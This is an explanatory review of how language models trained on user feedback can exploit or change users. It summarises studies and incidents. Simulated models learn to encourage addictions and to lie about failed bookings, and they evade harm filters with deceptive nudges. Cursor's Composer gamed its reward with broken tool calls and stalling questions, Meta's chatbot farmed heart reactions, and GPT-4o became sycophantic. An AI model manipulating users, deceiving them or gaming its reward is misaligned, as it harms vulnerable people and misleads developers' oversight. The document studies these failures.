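Only objections have a large effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that positive reactions could produce clear signals, but the effect of approval is limited. A probability can't rise above 1, so the log-ratio for a token with probability p can't exceed log(1/p), which is 0.69 for a 50% token and only 0.11 for a 90% one. An objection can lower the log-ratio without limit. Learning therefore depends more on objections as the model becomes more confident.

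The updates therefore shrink when Ana stops objecting, whatever her reason. The assistant may have worked out that she wants fish, or she may have grown used to pasta or got tired of repeating herself.

If Ana dislikes the pasta suggestion but gives up and asks about the weather, the model might become slightly more likely to suggest pasta. Kleine Buening and colleagues noticed that unrelated messages sometimes produced slightly positive log-ratios, as if moving on were a mild sign of satisfaction.

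But this doesn't mean training rewards the assistant for wearing her down. Suppose four weeks of pasta suggestions would end her objections. In the first week she says "Not pasta again", and the update makes pasta less likely. If she says "Fine" in the fourth week, that update can strengthen only the latest suggestion. The earlier suggestions get no credit for wearing her down, because the update doesn't account for how they affected her reply. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive to change her may be present, but this step of training keeps it hidden.

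A short credit horizon doesn't protect against influence that works immediately. If the assistant praises Ana's menu and she answers "Thank you, that's so kind!", the model may become more likely to praise her again. The third experiment showed that a user who dislikes filler praise can train the model to stop giving it, so a user who enjoys it could presumably train the model to give more.

Three changes to the method would let it reward slower influence:

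- **Adding up later rewards.** A developer could lengthen the credit horizon by adding Ana's satisfaction over the next three months to the log-ratio of tonight's answer.
- **Using later messages.** The software could put all of next month's messages in the prompt when it recomputes the probabilities, and not just her next one. If Ana had come to love pasta by then, the model would find tonight's suggestion more likely in hindsight, even if she objected to it tonight.
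- **Selecting adapters by later satisfaction.** A developer could train several adapters for each person with different settings and keep the ones whose users complain least after three months. An adapter that learned slowly might win because its user had given up complaining.

Developers could easily make the third change by accident, because they normally compare settings before releasing a product. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't choose settings based on users' later satisfaction. They did no systematic tuning, and they report that the single-user experiments weren't sensitive to the settings.

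Their experiments can't show whether the hidden incentive stays hidden in practice. The software gave each simulated user a fixed profile, the original request and the model's answer, but no record of earlier conversations, so the user couldn't form a habit, lose patience or become fond of the assistant. Preferences changed only when the researchers changed them. The conclusions about Ana follow from how the update works, and nobody appears to have tested them on people.

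### The researchers' own warnings

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that replies can teach a model to be evasive or misleading, or to break its safety rules. They are most concerned about users who deliberately steer a personalised model towards unsafe behaviour over many conversations. The method ignores irrelevant messages, but it can't tell a harmless request from a hostile one. They suggest, but did not test, adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's next message, so that the model uses them to interpret feedback. A principle such as "do not flatter" might stop Ana's thanks from strengthening the praise.

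Hwang and colleagues warn that users can change a model for the worse, and they also describe how the influence can run in both directions. A model may treat past approval as a reason to agree with someone's beliefs, which may make those beliefs firmer and lead the person to approve of agreement even more. They think this is more likely when a model learns about opinions and values than when it learns about style. They advise adapting to what people like without endorsing what people claim, and not treating approval as evidence that an answer was correct.

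A person's replies often mix preferences about style with preferences about content. If Ana writes "Stop lecturing me about salt", she may want shorter answers, or for the assistant to stop mentioning a risk to her health. Self-distillation would probably make the salt warning less likely in either case.

### Isolation, deletion and control

An advantage of separate weights is that other people's feedback can't change them. If Tom teaches his assistant to be rude, or a stranger tries to make another assistant give dangerous advice, Ana's adapter stays the same. With pooled weights, her assistant may change because of conversations she never took part in.

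Separate adapters isolate users' data only if that data isn't also used to train the shared base model. OPPU trains a separate adapter for each of its 100 test users, but its base model learned the task from other users' records. Those users have no adapter they could delete to remove their data's influence. If a developer later used Ana's conversations to improve the base model, deleting her adapter would not remove their influence on that model.

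Separate weights don't guarantee privacy either. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains personal agents on users' corrections and repeated questions. The agents run on people's own devices, which connect to a training server, so whoever runs the server may have access to the conversations. Chakravorty avoided this by keeping the scientist's documents and all the training text on his own computer. He trained adapters for models of up to 7 billion weights on a single laptop graphics processor, so local training is possible with good hardware. Tan and colleagues warn that a personalised model might accidentally disclose its owner's personal details, so the adapter file also needs protection.

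Deletion is simpler with separate weights than with pooled ones. If Ana's data has trained only her adapter, deleting every copy of the adapter removes what the model's weights learned from her. A pooled model has no separate part that belongs to her, so removing her influence exactly would mean retraining it without her data. Even with a separate adapter, a developer can't remove one thing it learned and leave the rest intact. The developer could save a copy every month so that Ana could return to the version from before a bad habit began, but she would lose everything useful the adapter had learned since.

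Hwang and colleagues recommend that users control how a system stores, changes and deletes their data. Their written list makes this easier, since Ana could read "prefers pasta, confidence 5" and correct it. But editing that line would not undo any training the adapter had already done with the line in its prompt.

Separate adapters would also make it easy to test whether a rise in a user's ratings came from the adapter or from a change in the user. Ana could switch her adapter off to get answers from the unchanged base model, then rate answers from both without knowing which was which. If she preferred the adapter's answers, that would suggest it had learned something about her. If her ratings had risen equally for both, a change in her would be the more likely cause. However, she might prefer the adapter's answers because they flatter her, and this test wouldn't detect that.

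The main disadvantage of isolation is that it can hide harm. If an adapter learns to exploit its user, nobody else receives its answers, so nobody else can complain about them. This makes it harder to check Williams and colleagues' untested prediction that user-specific adapters would worsen manipulation. Deleting a harmful adapter also does not undo its effects on the person. If Ana has come to cook only pasta, she will still do so when she starts again with a new assistant, and the new adapter will learn the habit from her.

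## Pooled training that singles out susceptible users

In tests with simulated users, Williams and colleagues found that other users' ratings did little to protect susceptible users from exploitation by a pooled model once it could tell the two groups apart. We might have expected more protection because a pooled model, unlike a personal adapter, answers everyone, including users who would rate exploitative behavior poorly.

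### Repeated training on simulated ratings

Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with about 8 billion weights that had already gone through safety training. They imitated a company that repeatedly deploys a model, collects ratings and retrains it. Each round had four steps:

1. The model held 160 conversations in an environment, each from a different starting situation.
2. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated the answers from 1 to 10.
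3. The software labelled the ten best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the ten worst thumbs-down, and ignored the other 140.
4. Training made the thumbs-up answers more likely and the thumbs-down answers less likely, and the changed model began the next round.

The fourth step used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on individual answers labeled good or bad, the kind of feedback a thumbs button provides. Many other methods of training on preferences need two answers to the same question and a judgment of which is better.

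Each rating was an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the rater assigned to each. If the rater assigned 60% to a score of 8 and 40% to a score of 7, the answer received 7.6. Williams and colleagues ranked conversations by these ratings because language models were very bad at imitating people who press a button only occasionally.

They built four environments and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 130,000 starting situations. No situation came up twice in a run, so the model had to learn general habits rather than answers to particular prompts.

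| Environment | Situation | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft | 1 | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking-assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | 2 | To claim success, avoid the subject or discourage the booking |
| Action-advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | 2 | To leave out the risks |
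| Political-questions | A user's question reveals their political views | 1 | To agree, however extreme the views |

In the first experiments, every user was susceptible ("gameable", in the researchers' term). The original model behaved well apart from some answers in action-advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. One therapy-talk user, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model praised the plan and told her how to avoid being caught.

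The simulated therapy-talk users want encouragement from the start, so the model learns to supply it and doesn't need to change them. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, lasting changes to what people value. A short credit horizon doesn't prevent feedback gaming here, because the reward comes immediately.

Action-advice comes closer to rewarding a change in the user. After the model's first answer, another language model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead with the action, and the software uses that probability to decide at random whether the user does. A user who goes ahead enjoys the experience and tends to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model can raise its later ratings by getting the user to act. Williams and colleagues admit that this link between harmful acts and better ratings is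 unrealistic.

### When 2% of users are susceptible

Real users differ, so the researchers repeated therapy-talk with a mix of two kinds of user. Both kinds had the same sorts of problems but differed in two ways.

The rater's instructions depended on the user. Among users who overspend, the rater was told that susceptible users wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision, while the others wanted it to tell them not to overspend. The same encouraging answer could therefore score high for a susceptible user and low for another user with the same problem.

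The other difference was in the notes the chatbot saw before the user's message. These imitated a product's memory feature and listed the user's age, job, history and character traits. Susceptible users had traits such as relying too much on the chatbot's guidance. Other users had traits that suggested independence, such as being willing to look at how an addiction affected their family.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. It treated susceptible users about as badly as it did when they made up a larger share of users.

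This can happen because training relies on users' ratings. A model that varies its answers at random will occasionally encourage a bad habit. Susceptible users may give that answer a thumbs-up, while others will probably give it a thumbs-down. The two groups differ most consistently in their notes, so training can make encouragement more likely after notes that describe a dependent person and less likely after other notes. In the worked example, this is the case where a pooled model recognises Ana and the 31% threshold no longer protects her.

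*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, a post by Williams and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, argues that the number of conversations with susceptible users probably matters more than their share. A model can learn about Paris even though only a tiny part of its training text is about the city. On this view, if a service has a million conversations a day, its model would have plenty to learn from if 2% of them (20,000) were with susceptible users, and perhaps even if only 0.1% (1,000) were.

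The selection step may have made rare users easier to learn from. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random batch of 160 conversations contains about three of them. If all three gave top ratings, they would supply three of the ten thumbs-up examples, or 30%. A developer who trained on every rating equally would give them less weight, so the 2% result might differ under other training methods.

To test the effect of the notes, Williams and colleagues compared how a model trained with 10% susceptible users responded to two versions of the same man. In both, he had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared losing his job because he was exhausted. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take a small dose. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it suggested exercise or meditation.

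The model also wrote out its reasoning before these answers, although it had not done so in training. In that reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, thousands of doctors were, according to the notes, certain the drug would kill the user, yet the model still recommended it in 19 of 20 attempts. Such reasoning doesn't reliably reveal why a model acts as it does, but writing it out did not stop the model from giving harmful advice.

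### Recognising users without being told

Notes that describe a user as gullible make it easy to tell who will reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues therefore tried four other ways of distinguishing the groups, this time with half of the users susceptible.

- **Favourite colour:** the notes showed that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described gullibility.
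- **Clear messages:** there were no notes, but susceptible users' first messages asked more openly for permission. This also sped up learning.
- **Subtle messages:** the messages made the groups hard to tell apart. The model struggled after one turn but had no trouble after two.
- **Identical openings:** both groups started with the same messages, so only the rest of the conversation could separate them. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

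The colour test suggests that removing sensitive notes is a weak safeguard. Any feature that correlates with susceptibility can become the cue, even if it means nothing to a person reading the notes. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may even have slowed learning by making the safety-trained model more careful.

However, these tests don't show that the model could identify susceptible users from faint cues if they made up only 2% of all users. If it kept the 75% and 20% rates with that mix, about 93% of its harmful conversations would be with users who weren't susceptible, and they would rate those conversations badly. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the mix of users. With cues this unreliable, a pooled model would probably learn to avoid harmful behavior more often.

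### Safety data and filters

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by adding examples of safe behaviour to each round of training. They used two public datasets of human judgements, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU SafeRLHF, and treated the preferred answers as thumbs-up examples and the rejected ones as thumbs-down. Even when safety data made up 75% of the training mix, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. A model can learn to answer safely in general and still make an exception for certain users, and the safety data may contain nothing that contradicts the exception.

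They also used GPT-4o-mini to judge conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a plain instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, they kept the harmful conversations but labelled them thumbs-down. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case, and the benefits of the better versions didn't add up when they were combined.

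In the booking-assistance task, filtering replaced one kind of deception with another. Without the filter, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. The filter removed those lies, so the model learned to talk people out of booking. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll gave an example from the study in which a user wanted tickets for an international film festival. The model replied that reading subtitles through several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. A user would soon discover a missing booking but might never discover that the model gave this advice to hide an error.

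The judge often missed such nudges, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. It also missed many of the subtler answers in action-advice.

Filtering failed in a different way in therapy-talk and political-questions, where the judge removed most of the harmful conversations but the model still learned to produce them. The LessWrong post suggests extrapolation as a possible explanation. Suppose the filter removes every answer that scores above 2 for harm. Among the remaining answers, users may still prefer one that scores 1.8 to one that scores 1.2. Training then moves the model towards slightly more harmful answers, and the model may continue past 2 even though it never trains on an answer that scores that high. If this explanation is right, a developer would have to remove unacceptable answers and also check whether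 users prefer the more harmful of the acceptable ones.

A developer could leave susceptible users' ratings out of training if a model could identify those users. When asked about this, Carroll thought the trained model might already contain the information needed to identify them. Nobody in the study tried this. Excluding the ratings would remove the reward for exploiting Ana, but the assistant would also stop learning from her legitimate complaints.

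### Why the standard tests missed it

Developers normally test a model before releasing it. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. The other checks whether the model praises an argument, poem or solution more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. In the toxicity test, the model completes 400 unfinished sentences, 25 times each, and the researchers count how often it writes something offensive.

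Even models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same on the tests as they had before training. The therapy-talk model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model. The tests contain no notes about a dependent user, so they don't trigger the behaviour. The safety data made the scores more misleading, because it improved them while the model went on harming susceptible users in therapy-talk.

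The harmful habits did, however, carry over easily to problems of the same type that the model had not trained on, and sometimes to other environments. For example, a model trained on action-advice consistently lied about failed bookings. The tests covered different things, so they could have missed the behaviour even if it had spread well beyond its original setting.

In a discussion below the LessWrong post, one of the researchers guessed that the same tests would give much worse results if a susceptible user's traits were added to each prompt. A developer could easily check this by comparing answers to prompts that differ only in the user's traits. But the developer would have to know which traits to vary, and few would think to vary the user's favourite colour.

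Newer tests look for manipulation much more directly than counting offensive sentences does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. The experiments measured how models tried to influence people and how people's beliefs and behaviour changed. But a test of this kind could miss a model that manipulates only a small group, unless the test included enough people from that group and gave the model the cues it would have in real use.

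### How far the simulations reach

The most obvious objection is that the researchers invented the users and told the rater that a susceptible person wanted encouragement, so it is no surprise that encouragement earned high scores. Kirk and colleagues' work with *PRISM-X* also showed that a language model can be a poor stand-in for a particular person. The instructions in the booking environment helped the model further by stating that users wouldn't know about an error unless the model mentioned it.

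Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show this behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. If a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers, a model could learn to target them. This answers the objection that most people are more sensible than the simulated users. But it doesn't settle whether training could find that minority from real ratings, since real people rate few answers and often for unrelated reasons.

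They considered an experiment with real users too costly and ethically difficult, and pointed instead to a study of people judging a model's work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that training on human feedback made a model better at convincing people its answers were right, but no better at the tasks. The people had only a few minutes to check each answer.

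That support is now weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claim, though they caution in a longer account that they have only partial evidence that the corrections overturn the findings. Carroll is also one of the two lead authors on the targeting study, which had relied on the original result.

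The short horizon is a less serious limitation for the 2% result. Therapy-talk needed only one turn, so the model could learn to exploit people without planning ahead. The study leaves open whether training over months would teach a model to make people susceptible.

Williams and colleagues repeated the experiments in the four environments with three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights, and harmful behaviour rose significantly in those too. But these models are from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the 2% experiment on a leading model from 2025 or 2026.

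### What changes with the model and the training method

The closest later test used small, older models. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They adapted every environment except booking-assistance and made half the users in each susceptible. Their main measure directly captures targeting, because it is the gap in harmfulness between answers to susceptible users and answers to others.

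They also used a different training method, GRPO, which generates several answers to the same prompt (five in this study) and strengthens those that score better than the others. The earlier setup picked the best and worst conversations from 160 different prompts, so a rare harmful answer could enter training if it scored well. With GRPO, if none of the five answers to a prompt is harmful, there is no harmful answer to strengthen on that prompt.

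Larger models weren't consistently safer. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's size and its largest gap. A value of −1 would mean that larger models always target susceptible users less, and +1 that they always target them more.

| Environment | Correlation between size and targeting |
|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | −0.84 |
| Action-advice | +0.81 |
| Political-questions | +0.72 |

Two differences between the advice environments seem to explain most of the reversal. In therapy-talk, the model plays a therapist and the notes state that the user is vulnerable. In this version of action-advice, it plays a general chatbot and must recognise susceptible users from how much their messages seek approval. When Eshuijs and colleagues gave the action-advice model a therapist's role, larger models no longer targeted users more than smaller ones did. When they also stated the users' traits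 and removed the differences in writing style, the results came close to those in therapy-talk. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are better at detecting and exploiting subtle signals.

The action-advice result is the more worrying one for general assistants, because they mostly work without a therapist's role or an explicit label. It is unknown whether the pattern continues in models far larger than 14 billion parameters.

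Safety training did help in therapy-talk. Among models with about 7 billion weights, the two without safety training developed large gaps, while the safety-trained ones showed little or none. But a model's initial behaviour did not reliably predict what it would learn. One model with 4 billion weights showed no increase in targeting during the first half of training, then overtook the smaller models. A developer who updates a model every few hours would therefore need to repeat the tests throughout deployment.

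The sycophancy test did better here than in the earlier study. Models that scored as less sycophantic before training later developed smaller gaps in the action-advice environment (a correlation of −0.87), but this pattern was not reliable in the other two environments. A test can help predict which models are at risk in a particular setting, even if it can't detect the targeting afterwards.

Models could also please susceptible users without causing harm, since asking the user questions was associated with higher ratings in both advice environments. Whether a model pleases these users in harmful or harmless ways depends partly on the answers it already tends to give.

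A minority of users can also change how a pooled model treats other users, even when the model doesn't target anyone. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that when 10% of the simulated users in the training data were biased, a model's overall rate of deception rose from 26.9% to 30.5%. An average score can detect this shift because it is general.

### Anonymous raters and personal adapters

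Paid raters are normally anonymous to the model, so it can't single them out as it did the susceptible 2%. Williams and colleagues note an exception for raters who hold the conversations themselves, because what they write can reveal their weaknesses. The model can also exploit a weakness that everyone shares without knowing anything about individual raters. For example, no booking user could see the tool's error, so the model didn't need to identify which users it could deceive.

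Williams and colleagues explain in a footnote that they made their untested prediction about personal adapters because separate adapters would personalise a model more finely than pooled training on user feedback does.

The test with identical openings gives one reason to agree. The pooled model acted harmfully in 20% of conversations with users who weren't susceptible and failed to do so in a quarter of conversations with users who were. Ana's own adapter wouldn't need to distinguish between the two kinds of user, because all of its feedback comes from her.

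But an adapter also has far fewer chances to produce an answer that works on her. Suppose a safety-trained model encourages a harmful plan once in every 1,000 conversations with someone like Ana. If she has 30 such conversations a month, her adapter has about a 3% chance of producing even one encouraging answer for her to reward. If a pooled model had a million users who talked to it as often, and 2% of them were as susceptible as Ana, it would give those susceptible users about 600 encouraging answers in the same month. Once training had made such answers more likely, the model could give one to Ana, even if it had never encouraged her before.

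Separate adapters may therefore exploit a person more precisely, while pooled training finds the methods sooner and spreads them to everyone who resembles the people they succeeded with. A developer who first trained a pooled model on user feedback and then added personal adapters could get both effects, since each adapter would start from a model that had already learned those methods.

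## Pooled updates in products people use

Cursor, Meta and OpenAI have all trained pooled models on feedback from real users, and have reported failures as well as gains. When a model's score rises but its service doesn't improve, there are two possible explanations, each requiring different evidence.

The model may have exploited the signal by finding answers that score well but aren't what the developer wanted. Or it may have changed the signal's source, the people who give the feedback, and gained from the change. Ana's assistant is exploiting the signal if it learns that she presses thumbs-up on any message that ends with "Enjoy your dinner!" It has changed the source if months of pasta have made her object less. An exploit works even on someone who has never used the assistant, whereas a gain from changed users appears only in people who have a history with it.

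All the failures the three companies have reported look like exploits. This may be because their models rarely gain from changing people, or because the companies have not published the measurements that would reveal such gains.

### Cursor Tab

Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on whether programmers accept or reject each suggestion. In their post on training Tab, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

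The training method requires this speed because its update formula is correct only for suggestions made by the model being trained. After each update, the stored suggestions come from an older model, so Cursor has to release the new model to get usable data. A programmer may therefore use several versions of Tab in one day.

The model produced by this training makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changes. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 40, the new one would make 79 and users would accept 51.2% of them, which is again about 40. Most of the improvement could therefore come from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. This benefits users because unwanted suggestions interrupt them, and it doesn't require any change in the users.

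Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report no exploit in Tab, but they describe an older filter in GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, that could respond to each user's habits even though all users shared it. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that the filter used 11 features to decide whether to show a suggestion. One was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, so the filter could treat someone who had just accepted one differently from someone who hadn't.

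### Composer

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, with rewards for correct and concise code. Jackson and colleagues added training on real sessions because they found a computer much easier to simulate than the person using it.

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In each cycle of about five hours, Cursor turns these reactions into rewards, adjusts all of the model's weights and runs a set of tests before releasing the result. Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5 with these results:

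| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

They give no starting levels or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how large or certain the gains are. The shorter wait may also explain some of the drop in complaints.

In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures that Cursor uses to test changes to the software around its models. The first, "Keep Rate", is the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model reads the user's replies and judges whether the user was satisfied. Pasting in an error report counts against the agent, and moving on to the next feature counts strongly in its favour. But a programmer who moves on without reading the code sends the same signal as one who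 has read it and approves.

Jackson and colleagues report two exploits. The first involved tool calls, the commands through which Composer reads files or runs programs. The training software discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose it has a 20% chance of completing a task, and the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The average reward for a real attempt is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call brings no penalty because the example never reaches training. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

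Tab's reward is deliberately set to zero when it makes no suggestion, because the user hasn't asked for one. A Composer user has asked for something, so doing nothing is a failure, but the discard rule kept that failure from being counted.

In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made asking worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

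Both exploits would have worked on a programmer's first day with Composer. Neither depended on making programmers more patient or less careful.

### Meta's "Love" reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to earn more "Love" reactions, shown as heart emojis, from users of Meta's chatbot. Users can hold a finger on an answer to choose this reaction, which they do for about 0.1% of messages.

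The researchers trained a classifier on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They then had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model write four answers to each prompt, and trained it towards the answer that scored best. On separate sets of prompts, they trained it in the same way for helpfulness and safety, using scores based on paid annotators' judgements. One such training run took one to two days on 256 high-end processors. This is pooled updating in separate rounds, with a fixed classifier predicting users' reactions during each round.

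The researchers compared three versions that differed only in how heavily training weighted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts received, compared with baseline | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
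| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if some people give many hearts. Because so few answers receive a reaction, a small group of enthusiastic users could strongly influence training.

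The clearest exploit was saying goodbye. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version began ending conversations unnecessarily, and it repeatedly said goodbye when one user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

But goodbyes can explain only a small part of the increase. Even if a "bye" doubled an answer's chance of a heart, raising the share of answers with one from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total number of hearts. Han and colleagues found that the main change was a more cheerful tone, and that the largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

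Cheerfulness is less clearly an exploit. Some people may prefer it, and a friendlier answer can be a better one when someone wants company. However, the aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%. The classifier was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals because people seldom give them hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness.

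Training gave the model no direct reward for changing people. The classifier scored one answer at a time and was fitted to reactions Meta had already collected, so an answer could not score higher by making someone fonder of the chatbot later. That could change if Meta refitted the classifier to reactions from people who had been using the cheerful version.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of answers with hearts went with 8% higher odds of returning. This doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people return, because someone who likes the chatbot from the start may both give more hearts and come back. But a company that picks its training signals by how well they predict return visits is running an outer loop with a two-week horizon.

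### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, in roughly the model's first year. It finished rolling out one of them on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

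The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the ratings, so we don't know how much they increased sycophancy.

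Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's stored tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

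This looks like an exploit of the signal. The new model was sycophantic as soon as people used it, and it was trained on ratings collected before its release, so those ratings could not have come from people it had changed. Earlier versions of ChatGPT may already have made some users fonder of agreement, which would have led them to rate agreeable answers more highly, but OpenAI's posts contain no evidence on this.

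After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a release, even if A/B results were good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI made these commitments within a week of the failure, so they don't show how well the new release process works. Outside evidence about later models is limited. In the study of college students' conversations, adding a profile of the student did not significantly increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1, but this tested the effect of memory, not of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

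### What would show that users had changed

According to Hyrax's (2026) summary of a report by Cursor, the share of AI-generated code still present after 60 minutes rose from 76% to 81%. Hyrax takes this to mean that more of the code is surviving review. It could also mean that programmers are reviewing less, and it is difficult to tell which from Cursor's figures.

Suppose a programmer removes an edit only if it has a fault and she checks it carefully enough to find the fault. If c is the share of edits she checks and f is the share with faults, the share she keeps is

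1 − c × f.

With invented values for c and f, two very different changes give the same result:

| | Edits checked | Edits with a fault | Edits kept | Edits kept with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 30% | 76% | 6% |
| After: better code | 80% | 24% | 81% | 5% |
| After: less checking | 63% | 30% | 81% | 11% |

The score rises by five percentage points in both cases. Better code slightly reduces the number of faulty edits that stay in the program, but less checking nearly doubles it.

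In a post on productivity, Cursor says that acceptance depends partly on a person's "threshold for applying generated code". More experienced programmers accept the agent's edits more often, by about 6% for each standard deviation of experience, though Cursor had expected the opposite. The threshold could also change within one person over time, which would make it part of the user's state.

Other figures show conditions that encourage developers to check less. Cursor (2026) reports that AI edits per developer have nearly tripled since the first week of January and that the median size of a proposed change has more than doubled. In a survey by JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools, Cursor users said agents generated 58% of their code on average. People may be using agents more simply because the agents have improved, so these figures don't show that people have become careless.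 Cursor also offers models from other companies, so even a proven change in its users might have little to do with Composer's training.

Stronger evidence would come from following the same people for several months in a trial like Google's advertising tests, with a frozen model for one group, an updated model for the other, and the same model for both at the end. The company would look for these patterns:

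| Measurement | If the model exploited the signal | If the users changed |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from people who have never used the assistant | Higher with the updated model from the start | No higher with the updated model |
| Scores from long-term users once both groups have the same model | No lasting difference between the groups | The groups still differ |
| Known faults that users find in a set of sample edits | About the same in both groups | Fewer in the group whose model kept updating, if they check less |

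Both things could happen at once, which would make the results mixed. The company would also have to track people who left, since their leaving can raise the average too. To learn whether a change was harmful, it would need to measure something other than approval, such as how well programmers could fix a fault without the agent.

These measurements will matter more if companies start training on slower feedback. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before the user returns to judge the finished result. Han and colleagues want to train for retention, engagement and trust. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the failed update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

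A longer credit horizon, OpenAI's remedy, should help with behaviour that pleases people at first and then annoys them, as constant flattery or needless goodbyes might. But it could also reward a model for making people easier to please, as with Ana's flattery. To avoid this, OpenAI would need to be able to tell whether long-term satisfaction rose because the answers got better.

### Can users expose bad behaviour?

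Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes cheating more likely but also harder to get away with. They say a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". Each exploit then serves as a bug report that developers can use to improve the training system. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition.

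The argument has some force in programming, because users usually notice when code doesn't run and may paste the error back into the conversation. People who ask a chatbot about a relationship get no such error message when the advice is bad.

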